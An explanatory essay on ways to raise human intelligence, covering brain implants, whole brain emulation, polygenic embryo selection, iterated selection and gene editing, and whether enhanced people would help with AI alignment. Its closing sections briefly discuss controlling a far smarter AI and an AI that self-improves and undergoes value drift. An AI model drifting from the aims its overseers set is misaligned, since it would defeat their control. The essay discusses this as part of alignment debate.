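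The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain handles far more than 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister had counted only deliberate choices, such as which key to press. Their total leaves out the muscle control people do without thinking, such as adjusting dozens of muscles from moment to moment while walking over rough ground. Other ways of counting give higher figures even for deliberate behaviour. A 2019 comparison of 17 languages found that people speak at about 39 bits a second.

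The criticism is fair as a point about the brain, but it only partly supports the case for a fast connection. It suggests that people could use an implant to control something complicated, such as an extra robotic arm, through the systems that already control movement. It doesn't show that they could choose ideas or words more quickly. However, the low figure for behaviour is a poor guide to how much thinking lies behind it. A doctor may weigh a great deal of evidence before giving a one-bit answer, yes or no. An implant that improved the weighing could be very valuable even if the answer was still one bit.

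An implant that only replaces the keyboard has the same limit as Engelbart's writing machine, because it saves only typing time. The gain might be larger if people could consult a computer in the middle of a thought without interrupting it, as they do with their own memory. But the computer would still have to find the right fact, and people can already ask an AI assistant for it aloud.

An implant that changes the brain's own activity could do more. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a test on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. A computer recorded the firing patterns that occurred when a patient remembered pictures correctly, and built a statistical model of them. It then stimulated the region with patterns from the model while the patient studied new pictures. Memory improved by roughly a third. Nobody knew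 what the patterns meant, so this is a fairly clear example of improvement without understanding. But there were only a few patients, many people with epilepsy already have poor memories, and the task was narrow.

In late 2026, brain implants are still for people who have lost an ability through illness or injury. In January 2024 Neuralink implanted a device with 1,024 electrodes in its first patient, who was paralysed below the shoulders. Many of the fine threads carrying the electrodes soon slipped out of place, but engineers changed the software to get more from the remaining electrodes, and the patient went on to move a cursor at about 8 bits a second. By January 2026 the company had enrolled 21 people in its trials. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease could speak through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with about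 97 per cent of the words correct. Calculated in the same way as for a typist, that is under 3 bits a second. That is a great help to somebody who can hardly speak, but a good typist is about four times as fast without an implant.

Neuralink's loose threads also show that trial and error suits an implant's software better than its electrodes. Engineers can rewrite the software that interprets the signals, test it the same afternoon, and go back to the old version if it fails. Each change to the electrodes requires another operation, with a risk of bleeding and infection. Healthy people would have good reason to refuse repeated operations for an uncertain benefit.

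### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. Its supporters argue that this requires knowing how the brain's parts work, but not how they produce thought together. For comparison, a laptop can run a 1980s video game by imitating the old console's chip one instruction at a time. The emulator's programmer has to know what the chip does with each instruction, but doesn't have to understand the game.

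Sandberg and Bostrom applied this reasoning to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Researchers would preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to trace every connection, and work out how each type of cell and connection behaves. Then they would simulate the network on a powerful computer. If the parts were accurate and the wiring correct, the copy should think as the original did, even if the researchers didn't understand how the brain produces thought.

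The weak point of copying a brain is that researchers don't know which details to include. A programmer copying a console chip has a manual that describes exactly what each instruction does, and can ignore the chip's other physical details, but there is no such manual for the brain. The strength of each connection matters, and hormones, slow chemical changes inside cells, and the cells that support the neurons may matter too. Without a theory, researchers have to include what seems important, run the copy, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

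Even a small worm's nervous system is difficult to copy. Scientists published a wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has turned it into a model that reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly, and it doesn't always show whether one cell excites or inhibits another.

The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 the international FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model from it. They gave every neuron the same simple properties and used each neuron's chemistry to estimate whether it excited or quietened its neighbours. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which neurons would respond and make the fly extend its mouthparts,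 although nobody had programmed in a theory of how flies decide to eat. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated body that could walk, groom itself and feed, although separate software worked out the detailed leg movements.

These results give the argument some support, since simple parts and a good map were enough to predict some simple behaviour. But the fly model does not learn, and reproducing a feeding reflex falls far short of reproducing what a particular fly has learned. A human copy would need to preserve what the person had learned, because a copy of a mathematician would be of little use without their knowledge of mathematics.

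The jump in size is also enormous. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has over a million times that volume. Another team's earlier map of a cubic millimetre of human brain took 1.4 million gigabytes of images, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take well over a trillion. Computing power is growing faster than scanning capacity. In November 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons, but they based the wiring on combined data from many animals, so the simulation was not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

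### Speeding up, duplicating and editing a copy

Chalmers pointed out that emulation, even if it succeeds in copying a person, is not itself an extendible method. A better scanner produces a more accurate copy, but even a perfect copy of an ordinary person would have only ordinary intelligence. Emulation resembles biological reproduction in this respect. To produce greater intelligence, researchers would have to do something to the copy that they couldn't do to the original.

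The easiest change to make to a copy of a brain would be to run it faster. At 100 times normal speed, the copy would do a year's thinking in under four days, and researchers would not need to understand it any better. This would help most with work that is almost entirely thinking, such as mathematics, and less with projects that involve waiting for cells to grow or machines to arrive. The extra speed might not let the copy understand anything new, just as a person who can't follow a proof in a year might still be unable to follow it in a century.

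With duplication, a research group would not have to wait decades for each new scientist. A computer could make a thousand copies of the best scientist as soon as there was hardware to run them. The copies would be less useful than a thousand different scientists, because they would start with the same habits, favourite ideas and blind spots. They could become more different by studying different subjects, but that would take time even if they thought faster than humans.

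Copies would also make changes to the brain much easier to test. Researchers could start two copies from the same saved moment, alter one, and give both the same exam. Neither would have seen the questions before, so there would be no practice effect, and both would have had the same childhood, education and sleep. Researchers could repeat the comparison hundreds of times. In an afternoon, they might detect small gains that now take thousands of participants to find, but they would still have to test whether the change helped anyone other than the person copied.

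Editing a copy of a brain would be more promising than operating on a living one because researchers could add neurons to one region, strengthen connections in another, and return to the saved version when something went wrong. This would give them most of what they need for trial and error and cannot get from a living brain. They could also try several changes together to find improvements that work only in combination.

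Yudkowsky's warning about parts that depend on one another would still apply to editing a copy. He expected some kinds of madness to take a while to appear, so a copy might pass an afternoon's examination and break down a month later. Running the copy faster would shorten the wait, but it would not help researchers recognise a slight change in the copy's personality or in what it cares about. The copy itself might consider the change an improvement.

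Testing edits on a copy might also mean experimenting on a person. If the copy is conscious, a bad edit could make it suffer, and a thousand trials could frighten or damage a thousand minds. Yudkowsky described restoring a backup after a failed change as being murdered and replaced by an earlier version. One of his readers disagreed and compared it to forgetting a day. That comparison fits a copy that has run for an afternoon better than one that has run for several years and formed friendships.

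## Selecting and editing genes whose workings are unknown

Parents can already choose among their embryos, while copying a human brain is still a distant prospect. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a service, launched by the American company Nucleus in June 2025, that compares a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence, height and risk of disease. The predictions are polygenic scores, and nobody knows what most of the genetic variants in them do in the brain. Parents who use the scores to choose a more intelligent child are therefore doing so without understanding how intelligence works. The method largely avoids the evolutionary objection because it only combines variants that healthy people already carry.

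### How a score predicts without explaining

To build a score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. People's DNA commonly differs by a single letter at millions of places. At each place, the researchers check whether people with one letter do slightly better on average than people with the other. Suppose each copy of a G at one place goes with an extra 0.05 IQ points. An embryo inherits one letter from each parent, so it has zero, one or two Gs there and gets 0, 0.05 or 0.1 points. A computer repeats this for thousands or millions of places and adds up the points.

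The researchers don't need to know what the G does to use it for ranking embryos. It may alter a protein that nerve cells use, or it may do nothing itself but lie close to another variant that matters. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants usually come together, and a G that reliably accompanies the variant that matters is as useful for ranking as that variant itself.

Researchers usually measure a polygenic score's accuracy by the share of a trait's variance it explains, which is the square of its correlation with the trait. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) built a score for cognitive ability from 130,199 variants, using results from about 235,000 people. It explained 4.3 per cent of the variance among 919 young Greek men. Their score for height explained 24.8 per cent in another group.

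### The best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and later transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, technicians can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo. If the parents then take the embryo with the highest score instead of a random one, the expected gain is

gain = E(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the score among siblings, in IQ points. E(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations.

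If a score explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points, across the population. Only half of that variance is found among embryos from the same parents, so their predictions have a standard deviation of 4.7/√2, or 3.4 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from choosing it is about 5.2 points.

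The table gives the gain in IQ points for scores of different accuracy.

| Embryos | E(n) | Score explains 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of ten embryos with a polygenic score that explains 10 per cent of the variance in intelligence would add about five IQ points, roughly the gain from one extra year of school in the most favourable studies. Choosing from 100 embryos instead would add only about three more. Improving the score also has diminishing returns, because doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance.

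### What couples lose in practice

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. Karavani and colleagues report that an IVF cycle typically yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. The 2026 study *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* covered 310 cycles with unusually good prospects, and even these averaged fewer than six embryos each. With five embryos, the gain in the example falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. Older mothers tend to have fewer usable embryos, because about 35 per cent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 per cent when she is 40.

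The best embryo may also fail to produce a baby. The second best of five gives an average gain of only 1.7 points, and the third, as the middle one, gives none. If each transfer has an even chance of success and the parents transfer the embryos in order from best to worst, the average gain is about 2.2 points.

Real clinics lose more of the gain than that. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used records from two groups of IVF patients to model every stage, from collecting eggs to miscarriage. Selecting the best of ten embryos with a 2016 score was expected to add about three points, but the model put the gain at 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. The same losses would reduce the 5.2 points in the example to between about 0.7 and 1.2. Many of these patients had trouble conceiving, so young, fertile couples who used IVF only to select an embryo would probably lose less.

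Ancestry also matters, because most people in the large genetic studies have European ancestors. Variants that are usually inherited together in one population may not be in another, so a variant that marks a nearby causal one in Norway may not do so in Nigeria. Herasight, an embryo-testing company, found that its intelligence score kept about 66 per cent of its strength among African American children and 59 per cent among East Asian American children, though the second group had only 136 members. For families in these groups, a five-point gain would shrink to about three.

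Parents can learn little about their own child from even a correct average. Karavani and colleagues tested their height score in 28 large families with grown children. The highest-scoring child was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the sibling average in five. The IQ score was far less accurate than the height score.

### How accurate are the newest scores?

A score can predict well across the population and still be bad at ranking embryos. Educated parents may pass on certain variants and also keep more books at home. If the books help the child, the variants will be correlated with higher test scores even if they have no effect themselves. Siblings share a home, and each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants, so researchers can remove most of this problem by comparing siblings. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo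 Selection* that such tests are especially important for embryo companies, because their business is comparing members of one family.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev assumed that the usual kind of polygenic score could explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. By the formula, that limits the average gain from selecting among ten embryos to about six points. Gusev considered this small, noting that a person's IQ result differs by an average of eight points between two tests a month apart. But most of that difference is noise, and a real average gain of six points would matter to a large group.

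The companies report higher figures. According to the magazine Aporia, Herasight's score correlated at about 0.40 with test results across the population and 0.36 between siblings. The second figure is equivalent to 13 per cent of the variance, just under Gusev's limit. But the main test was 13 quick questions, and people who took it twice often got different results. After correcting for this noise, Herasight estimated that the score explained about 20 per cent of the variance in underlying ability. Nucleus reports about 19 per cent for its model and a gain of 7.2 points from ten embryos, which agrees with the formula.

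The correction is reasonable, because parents care more about a child's ability than about luck on one short test. If the tests behind Gusev's limit were equally noisy, the same correction would raise it from 14 per cent to about 23. Critics and companies may therefore differ by only a point or two on the gain under ideal conditions. But outsiders can't fully check the companies' figures, because Herasight keeps its exact method secret for commercial reasons.

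In British data, variants associated with higher intelligence in their carriers tended to be associated with lower intelligence in the carriers' children who had not inherited them. Gusev doubts that the variants really have opposite effects in parents and children, and suspects an unidentified bias in the studies. If so, the people who build scores from such data still don't know everything the scores measure.

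### Companies, critics and the law

Nucleus says that the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos typically differ by 14.3 IQ points. That difference is twice the gain from choosing the best embryo instead of a random one. Gusev had already objected to this kind of comparison, because parents who skip the test can expect an average embryo, not the worst one.

In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, told Nucleus to change or drop several claims. It found no adequate evidence that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and announced an appeal. It was still offering predictions of intelligence in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded a year earlier that clinics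 should not yet offer polygenic embryo screening, even for disease, and that choosing embryos for intelligence lay outside reproductive medicine.

Other critics object to the purpose as well as the accuracy. The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls such firms "new eugenics companies" (Coast FM, *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*). Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, rejects the comparison and says the service is mainly about reducing the risk of disease. Fechtel argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that the companies push parents into making their children compete from the beginning of life. D'Agostino (2026) worries in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are buying an advantage that others can't afford.

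Defenders reply that parents are more sensible than this suggests. In an interview summarised in diyhpl.us' *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly explains that most parents don't simply take the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, because they also weigh health and other traits. This reduces the expected gain in intelligence. Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) says that the companies have divided scientists too.

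American law leaves most decisions about embryo testing to the companies and their customers. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* noted in 2021 that the United States lacked regulation of embryo testing. The company Genomic Prediction then screened embryos only for a very low predicted IQ, but its co-founder Stephen Hsu expected that the public would demand more and that some company would supply it. Neither the advertising body nor the medical society can ban the service. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that a regulator has approved, but some couples have avoided this limit by asking for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company.

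### Iterated embryo selection

A single selection can never do much, because it only picks the best of what two parents happen to produce. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published a paper on a way to repeat it within months. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes their four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and pick those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
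3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Nobody would be born until the last round. Five rounds of six months each would take two and a half years, compared with more than a century for five human generations.

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The formula gives that figure for a score that explains half the variance in IQ, so their gains from a single selection match the last column of the table above. They put the limit for repeatedly picking the best in ten at 65 points after five rounds and 130 points after ten, but expected smaller gains in practice because of diminishing returns.

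Today's scores fall well short of that assumption. At 20 per cent, five rounds would add at most about 36 points, and at 10 per cent about 26. The true figures would be lower for two reasons. Once all the selected cells carry the better version of a variant, further selection gains nothing from it. The score also gets less accurate with each round, because chromosomes are cut and rejoined when eggs and sperm form, which gradually separates the variants in the score from the nearby variants that cause the effect.

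Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that breeding from a few embryos would cause inbreeding. Researchers could avoid this by starting with many donors, but the children would then be less closely related to the couples who raised them, and more closely related to one another. Gwern guessed that developing the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, which means many families might have to share them.

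The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, as *Iterated embryo selection* explains. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs this way years ago and got healthy pups from them. In September 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into emptied donor eggs and got the nuclei to discard half of their chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and their chromosomes were abnormal. This method also uses up a donor egg each time, so it is poorly suited to many rounds of selection.

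The philosopher Robert Sparrow called the general idea "in vitro eugenics". *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* reproduces an abstract in which Sparrow suggests that scientists might first use it to study how genetic disorders pass through generations. Shulman and Bostrom considered more ambitious uses. They expected ordinary embryo selection to have "significant impacts, but likely not drastic ones" over 50 years, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. They thought the repeated version could bring very large changes.

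### Selecting before the embryo exists

Iterated meiotic selection would select among cells grown in a dish instead of embryos. Most human cells have two copies of each chromosome. In meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm, a cell shuffles the two copies and passes on only one. Researchers would induce meiosis in a dish, grow each resulting cell into a batch, read the DNA of a few cells from each batch, and keep the batch with the best score. They would then fuse cells from two good batches to restore the double set of chromosomes, and start again.

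Selecting eggs and sperm is more effective than selecting embryos because a good egg is often fertilised by a bad sperm, and the two cancel out. With the 10 per cent score, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 5.2 points, while combining the best of ten eggs with the best of ten sperm would gain 7.3.

Choosing individual chromosomes would be better still. If technicians could take the better copy of each of the 22 ordinary chromosomes from each parent, keeping each chromosome whole, the same 10 per cent score would predict a gain of about 17 points. Only about one embryo in 18 trillion would have this combination by chance. This is Ashby's advantage of searching part by part, and it too depends on the parts hardly affecting one another.

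Repeated meiotic selection might raise the score by ten standard deviations. In the example, one standard deviation of the score in the population corresponds to 4.7 IQ points, so the predicted gain would be 47 points. But researchers are still trying to develop the technique for human cells. They would also have to restore the chemical marks on DNA that eggs and sperm normally carry and that control which genes are active. Cells with the wrong marks can produce a sick baby or no baby at all, even if their DNA is good.

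### Editing many variants at once

Editing would let researchers add variants that neither parent has. Tools such as CRISPR can cut or rewrite DNA at a chosen spot, and multiplex editing does this at many spots in the same cell.

A simple model shows how many edits a large gain would take. Suppose that 10,000 variants account for half of the variance in IQ, all equally strong and each with two equally common versions. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so half of its variance is 112.5. If each copy of the better version adds a points, then 10,000 × a²/2 = 112.5, so a is 0.15. A hundred successful edits, each changing one copy, would add 15 points. Real variants differ in strength, so researchers could do better by starting with the strongest, but they would still need dozens of edits for a noticeable gain.

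Editing also requires more understanding than selection. A variant that is merely near the causal one is good enough for choosing an embryo, because the embryo comes with the whole stretch of DNA. Editing only the nearby variant has no effect, so researchers have to find out which variant is the cause. If only a third of their 100 targets are causal, they gain five points instead of 15 but still run the risks of all 100 edits. The tools sometimes cut in the wrong place, delete long stretches of DNA, or change some of an embryo's cells and miss others.

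The only people known to have been born from edited embryos had far simpler changes. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins after trying to give them a natural variant that protects against HIV. The edits did not reproduce that variant exactly, and a Chinese court later sent He to prison for three years. Since 2015, US budget laws have stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In May 2025 three international gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on such pregnancies. But later that year a new American company called Preventive announced that it had $30 million from investors for research on editing embryos to prevent disease.

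### Where ignorance does harm

Many variants affect several traits, but a score for one trait doesn't measure their effects on the others. Gusev cites genetic correlations with IQ of 0.21 for autism and −0.25 for conscientiousness. In a simulation, choosing the embryo with the highest score for years of education out of ten multiplied the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4. If 1 in 100 children would otherwise have developed it, that is about four extra cases per 1,000 children.

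Herasight looked for such problems in American children aged nine and ten, and the results were mostly good. Children with higher intelligence scores had fewer attention problems and psychotic-like symptoms, and no more autistic traits. This is somewhat reassuring about a single round of selection. But the company compared children from different families, so comfortable homes could explain part of the pattern. Some mental illnesses also appear only later in life.

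Side effects that hardly matter after one selection could become serious after many. Suppose that genes account for half of the variation in IQ and 40 per cent of the variation in conscientiousness, and that the correlation of −0.25 holds throughout. A gain of 5 IQ points would lower conscientiousness by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. A gain of 100 points would lower it by about one and a half, leaving a typical person less conscientious than 93 per cent of people today. A research group of such people would be highly intelligent but might not finish its work. Selecting for conscientiousness at the same time would prevent this, though IQ would then rise more slowly. However, researchers can only do this for traits that somebody has measured.

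Scores can also reflect how a society treats people. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would then predict poor reading. Comparing siblings would not reveal that the school ban was the cause, because a red-haired child would still read worse than a dark-haired brother or sister. If the country lifted the ban, the score would stop predicting how well children read.

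*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* warns that a changed environment can change what a genetic score predicts. Many of today's scores rely on data from British volunteers born between the late 1930s and 1970. Some of the variants in these scores may have helped children sit still in 1950s classrooms. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 will grow up with AI tutors and may need other strengths.

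Predictions are least reliable far outside the range of people researchers have studied. In the simple model of 10,000 variants, an average embryo has 10,000 of the worse copies, and replacing them all would add 1,500 IQ points. An IQ score that high is meaningless, so adding up effects must stop working somewhere beyond the ordinary people it describes. Nobody knows whether it fails at 20 points above the existing range or at 100.

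Farm animals suggest that the limit could be a long way off. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the newer birds weighed 4.2 kilograms, more than four times as much as the older ones. Breeders had pushed body weight far beyond its old range. But fast-growing chickens are also prone to lameness and heart failure, which breeders learned by raising them.

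Breeders weighed their birds in every generation, so they could see what each round of selection had done and adjust. In iterated selection, researchers couldn't measure intelligence between rounds, because they would be selecting among cells in a dish. They would rely on the same prediction five or ten times in a row and learn whether it was right only after a child had grown up.

### Iteration and bootstrapping

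Repeatedly selecting cells in a dish doesn't improve the score or the laboratory methods, so the tenth round is no easier than the first and probably gains less. The process becomes bootstrapping only if the people who grow from those cells become scientists and improve the method that produced them. That takes about 25 years, however quickly the laboratory work goes.

Embryo selection for intelligence is improving quickly without help from the people born through it. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of variance in intelligence that polygenic scores could explain rose from about 4 per cent to nearly 20, by the companies' figures. The predicted gain from choosing the best of ten embryos rose from about three IQ points to seven. Ordinary researchers achieved this, partly by correcting for noisy tests and partly by using larger samples and better statistics. Gwern dates the birth of the first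 baby chosen with a polygenic score to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is six.

Cleverer geneticists would probably have made only a limited difference to some of this work. According to Karavani and colleagues, genetic scores for years of education explained 3.2 per cent of the variance when about 300,000 people had been studied, and 11 per cent when the number reached 1.1 million. A few extra IQ points do little to speed up the collection of DNA samples. They might help more with turning stem cells into eggs, which depends on ideas and skilled experiments.

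A group of people with a gain of 50 points might find methods that nobody can now imagine. To achieve this gain within one generation, researchers would have to run many rounds in the dish and trust the prediction well beyond anything they had tested. More careful researchers would stop after a round or two, let the children grow up, and test them before going further. They would need about 140 selected people and 140 others to confirm a five-point gain reliably, according to the 16/d² rule, and would complete four such rounds in a century.

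## Whether aims survive, and whether there is time

Value drift can change people's aims even when every round of enhancement makes them more capable. Researchers who wait 25 years to test a group of selected children can find out whether the children are cleverer, but will have more trouble telling whether they share the aims of the people who began the project. The wait is also a problem because many of those who most want cleverer humans want them to help make advanced AI safe, and the AI may arrive first.

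### How small changes in values add up

Judges who adopt each successful change can keep up with the group's ability, but their values shift along with everyone else's. Suppose each round makes people 2 per cent less concerned about strangers, and nobody can detect a change smaller than 5 per cent. In each round, the judges compare the candidate with themselves, notice nothing wrong, and adopt the change. After 20 rounds, the group's concern for strangers has fallen by a third.

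If the changes had gone in random directions, they would mostly have cancelled out, leaving a typical shift of about 9 per cent. A method that keeps pushing people in the same direction is therefore more dangerous than one with varied side effects.

The group could instead compare each round with people who have never been enhanced. They would notice a large shift in values but might misread it. Someone who gives up bacon after learning how pigs live on factory farms may seem to have new values, when they have only applied an old dislike of cruelty to new facts. Ordinary people's values also change as they grow up, and most are glad of it. Their gladness is weak evidence that the change was good, though, because someone who had lost all sympathy for others would probably not miss it.

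### Which methods carry the most risk

tsvibt, whose real name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, considers value drift much more likely with whole brain emulation than with the other methods in his overview. One reason is that people's values depend heavily on structures beneath the cortex. These structures are more varied than the cortex, so scientists would need to do more work to model them accurately. A team in a hurry might get a copy's reasoning right well before its feelings.

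His other reason is that researchers would have to fill the gaps in the copy with whatever seemed to work. Normal development and upbringing supply those details in a child, but engineers would choose them for an emulation by running tests. A copy could pass every test of reasoning even if its affection for its family were slightly damaged.

The other methods start with a working human brain and modify it. A child who grows from an edited embryo still has a human body and a human childhood. This ranking is only tsvibt's judgement, since nobody has yet emulated a person, but his reasons are plausible. They are also grounds for caution about using signalling molecules to restore a childlike ability to learn in adults, which he thinks might work. An adult in that state might pick up new values as easily as new skills.

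### Would enhanced people keep ordinary human values?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are not very worried about value drift in modestly enhanced people. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* describes humans as "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. According to the page, any remaining problems should be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

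Those conditions suit adults better than embryos. A project can get to know an adult before enhancing them, but nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. With genetic methods, the project would have to wait for the children to grow up and then decide which of them to trust.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* compares human values to a target that people drew around where their own arrows had landed. The best way to hit it again is to shoot similar arrows in a similar way. Enhanced children would grow up in many families, schools and countries, and would join existing institutions. Because biology changes slowly, voters and governments would also have more time to think about each step.

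This argument is convincing for small gains, because millions of people are already two standard deviations above average in intelligence and their values are not alien to everyone else. The argument is less convincing for people much smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, considers a future with millions of people whose IQs might reach 300 or more. AI developers can stop a model, restore an earlier version, copy it and read some of its reasoning, but nobody can do these things with a person. The creators of enhanced people would control little beyond the genome. To shape character through it, they would need to know how genes affect character, and they could learn this only from far less extreme people. Each experiment would take about 20 years. Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of an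 enhanced generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths.

A reader who commented on the essay about arrows thought that 1 per cent would be tolerable, because the other enhanced people could deal with them. Even at that rate, a team of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one cheat. The other members, being about as clever, could probably catch a lone cheat, but they would help much less if the method had shifted everyone's values in the same direction. The reader imagined handing the future to about ten enhanced clones, each with different genetic edits, so that they would not all share the same flaw. This is sensible for the same reason that random changes partly cancel out.

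Millidge also argues that people learn their morals mostly through culture and language, and that language models already understand those morals well. But someone can understand morals well without following them, as a con artist does when he uses that understanding to choose victims. People have a lot of experience raising children who care about others, and the usual methods work fairly well without control over the child's brain. Millidge is right that developers have far more control over an AI, but they also need more control, because they can't rely on it to develop like a human child.

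The evidence therefore favours taking small steps and studying each enhanced generation for a long time before creating the next, which is difficult for anyone who believes time is short.

### Why some people want cleverer humans first

The alignment problem is how to build an advanced AI that reliably acts as people would want. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, tsvibt argues that people can't solve it by trying things and fixing what fails, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. He argues that they would have to understand the problem in advance, which takes brainpower. If he is right, people would have to raise human intelligence by trial and error to produce minds that can solve the alignment problem without trial and error.

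Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't tell whether they have a solution. They compare them to alchemists, who believed they were learning to make gold, and contrast them with Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few hints in the evidence. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't.

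Self-knowledge may not improve with intelligence, since clever people can also be very good at defending their mistakes. In the online discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant suggested that if the main fault is overconfidence, research organisations could change their habits instead of their members' brains. Another pointed out that alignment research is only a few years old and has had little money. Changing habits or funding the field better would be much quicker to try than breeding more intelligent people. But careful habits mainly help people reject bad ideas, and tsvibt thinks the field also lacks good ones.

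### Seven standard deviations

In his overview, tsvibt wants to create many people who are seven standard deviations above average (an IQ of 205). If ability follows a bell curve that far out, one person in a billion reaches six standard deviations and one in a trillion reaches seven. Among the world's eight billion people, about eight would then reach six, and almost certainly nobody would reach seven.

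He chose this target because he believes AI raises philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available. He aims just above the best living minds and no higher, because every further change to how humans develop adds risk. Raising the whole population by one standard deviation would produce only about eight people at his target, so he prefers a method that could bring any child to that level.

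Seven standard deviations measures how rare a person is, not how hard alignment is. Alignment might need only a few more years of work by ordinary scientists, or it might be too hard even for someone with an IQ of 205. No existing test could confirm that somebody had reached this level, and adding up the effects of genetic variants may stop working well below it.

A participant in the *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* discussion asked why someone with an IQ of 200 should be able to control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another replied that, instead of controlling it, they would have to design it to want the right things, which they could do before it became so clever. This answers the question about control, but the designers would still need to know that the AI would keep wanting those things as it improved, because an AI that improves itself can also suffer value drift.

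Enhanced adults could start work sooner than enhanced children. Researchers might one day edit the genes in an adult's brain cells, but tsvibt puts the gain at two or three standard deviations at best, because many genes are no longer active and the brain is past its best periods for learning. Someone who began four standard deviations above average could in theory reach seven. But the editing tools are currently hard to deliver to the brain.

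### Yudkowsky's two positions

In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected people to build AI before they could greatly enhance a human mind. His extreme example was copying a person into a computer and upgrading the copy. Anyone who could scan a brain that well would probably have more computing power than an AI needs, and upgrading the copy safely would require understanding the brain well enough to build an AI instead. He compared enhancing a mind to enlarging a bird or fitting it with jet engines, and thought it would be easier "to build a 747 from scratch".

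He was no more hopeful about milder methods. A drug that raised an average person's IQ to 140 would achieve little, because a project can already recruit people with that IQ. He feared that regulators would block human experiments, and noted that even geniuses take years to master a subject. But he was not very confident in this view, and said he might change jobs if somebody found an easier and safer way to enhance people.

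Yudkowsky's argument about upgrading a copy applies less to embryo selection, which doesn't require anyone to understand the brain. His points about regulation and training still apply fully.

Yudkowsky and Soares now consider human enhancement the most promising of several ways to use the time an AI shutdown would provide. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, invites biologists, investors and policymakers to help. It suggests that smarter people might also write better treaties, or advance medicine so quickly that the world would have less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

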